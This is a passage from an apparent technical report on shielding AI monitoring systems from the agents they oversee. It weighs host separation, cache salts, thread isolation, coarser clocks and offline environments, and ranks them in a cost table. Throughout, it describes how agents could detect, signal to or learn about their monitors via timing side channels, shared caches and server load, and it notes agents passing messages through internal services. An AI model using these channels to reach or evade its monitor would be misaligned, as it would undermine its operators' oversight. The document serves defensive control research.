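None of these measures affects leaks through a shared processor or graphics chip. Separate hosts remove those leaks, and the number of extra hosts depends on what the operator separates. Suppose each host has 64 cores and each of 1,000 agents uses 2. The agents fit on 32 hosts if they share, but need 1,000 if each has its own. Separating only the monitors takes far fewer extra hosts. If the monitors' programs need the equivalent of 3.2 hosts, agents and monitors together fit on 35 shared hosts, or on 36 if the monitors have their own, an increase of about 3 percent. The agents can then no longer reach the monitors through these leaks, though agents that share a host can still signal to one another.

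Placement within a server can help at even lower cost. Using separate memory controllers nearly eliminated the leak that Song, Cao and colleagues found between chips. This requires no new hardware, though it gives the operator less freedom in assigning work. Partitioning a chip is less dependable, since information still leaked between partitions in several experiments.

Many processors run two threads on each core, which share the core's smallest caches and its calculating units. Switching this feature off ends leaks between threads that run on one core at the same time. How much output this loses depends on the work. If the second thread raises a core's output by a quarter, switching it off loses a fifth of the total. An operator can avoid much of that loss by letting threads share a core only when they belong to the same trust domain. Neither measure would have stopped the leak through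 the memory controller, because programs on different cores still share larger caches and main memory.

Making an agent's clock less precise takes no computing power, but it makes the agent worse at work that involves measuring speed and gives only limited protection. Sun and Xiao cite work from 1991 on "fuzzy time", which blurs a computer's clocks and reduces how much timing channels can carry without closing them. Rounding to whole seconds has a similar limitation, because averaging a few hundred measurements that start at random moments will still reveal a difference of 68 milliseconds.

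Confidential computing protects a virtual machine by encrypting its memory. For an operator worried about its agents, it makes sense to protect the monitor this way, because encrypting an agent's virtual machine would make the agent harder to watch. The encryption hides memory contents but not how long operations take, and protected programs may still share caches and memory controllers with other programs.

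### Offline work, extra checks and pauses

OpenAI's offline training environment keeps leaked information inside the company but, as its own tests showed, doesn't stop sandboxes from exchanging it. It is also inconvenient, because researchers have to bring in all the software and data the agents need. They usually do this through internal services like the one the agents used as a message board, so an offline environment has to separate the users of those services especially carefully.

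Running each container inside its own small virtual machine adds little overhead. A start-up time of 125 milliseconds is 0.02 percent of a ten-minute session. However, the virtual machine does little to prevent timing side channels and can make the agent harder to monitor.

Monitoring costs more. At OpenAI's overhead of roughly 20 percent, 55 days of monitoring use as much computation as 11 days of the agents' own work. The company's pause in training its most capable models also lasted 11 days, about 3 percent of a year. The two are not quite comparable, because the chips can do other work during a pause, but a competitor may gain time that the company can't recover. A pause removes leaks only if the company repairs them while training is stopped.

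On a public service, checks for suspicious requests can also block honest customers, because some of them behave much like an observer. Sun and Xiao give the example of companies that send batches of long documents and ask for one-word classifications. An observer who imitates them differs only in the text, so a rule that looks at timing, length and account details would block these companies as often as the observer. An operator watching its own agents is in a better position, because it knows what requests the harness should produce and can refuse everything else.

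Addagada also proposes auditing the customers with the most valuable data more often. In a simulation with ten customers, this cut an attacker's expected gain by 12.6 percent compared with random audits. A larger simulation showed 58 to 67 percent fewer breaches, but Addagada acknowledges that the simulated attacker tended to pick the customers who faced the most audits. A real attacker would presumably avoid them.

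### Which measures to adopt first

An operator should start by giving the monitor its own trust domain, with a salt or account that the harness sets and the agent can't change, separate hosts and, if possible, separate model servers. The salt stops the agent from matching the monitor's cached instructions, and the separate servers stop it from noticing the monitor's load. If monitoring adds 20 percent to the computation, the monitors already need a sixth of the total capacity, so a large operator can reserve whole servers for them and leave little of that capacity idle. The main drawback is that agents can't use the monitors' spare servers during a busy hour.

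The table ranks this and the other measures by how much protection they give for their cost. The ranking is a judgement based on the measurements and examples above, and it applies to an operator that runs both the agents and the monitors.

| Rank | Measure | Price | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A separate trust domain for the monitor | Almost nothing for the salt; about 3 percent more hosts in the example | Whatever the agent learns from refusals and documents |
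| 2 | Separating the users of internal services, and placing work on separate memory controllers | Engineering time and less freedom in scheduling | Leaks through other shared parts |
| 3 | A salt for each customer or group of agents | 20 percent more prefill in the example; much more if users share long openings | Signals from load; leaks within a group |
| 4 | A virtual machine for each agent, in an offline environment | Short start-up delays; slower access to software and data | Signals between agents on one host |
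| 5 | Letting only one trust domain use a core at a time | Up to a fifth of output in the example | Shared larger caches and memory |
| 6 | A separate host for every agent | About 30 times as many hosts in the example | Networks, internal services and model servers |
| 7 | SafeKV, CacheSolidarity or Mirage | Little extra waiting for most users | Confirmation of a known text |
| 8 | Random delays or a coarser clock | Up to several seconds per answer, or less useful agents | Anything that repeated measurement can reveal |

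A public provider with many customers would rank a separate salt for each customer first, because it can't choose whom it serves. SafeKV, CacheSolidarity and Mirage rank low here because they were designed to stop strangers from reconstructing long private prompts, while an agent may need only a single yes-or-no answer about its monitor. They are more attractive to a provider whose servers are nearly full and whose customers' prompts begin with the same long text. Even then, sharing only a fixed, public system prompt provides much of the same benefit and is far easier to check.
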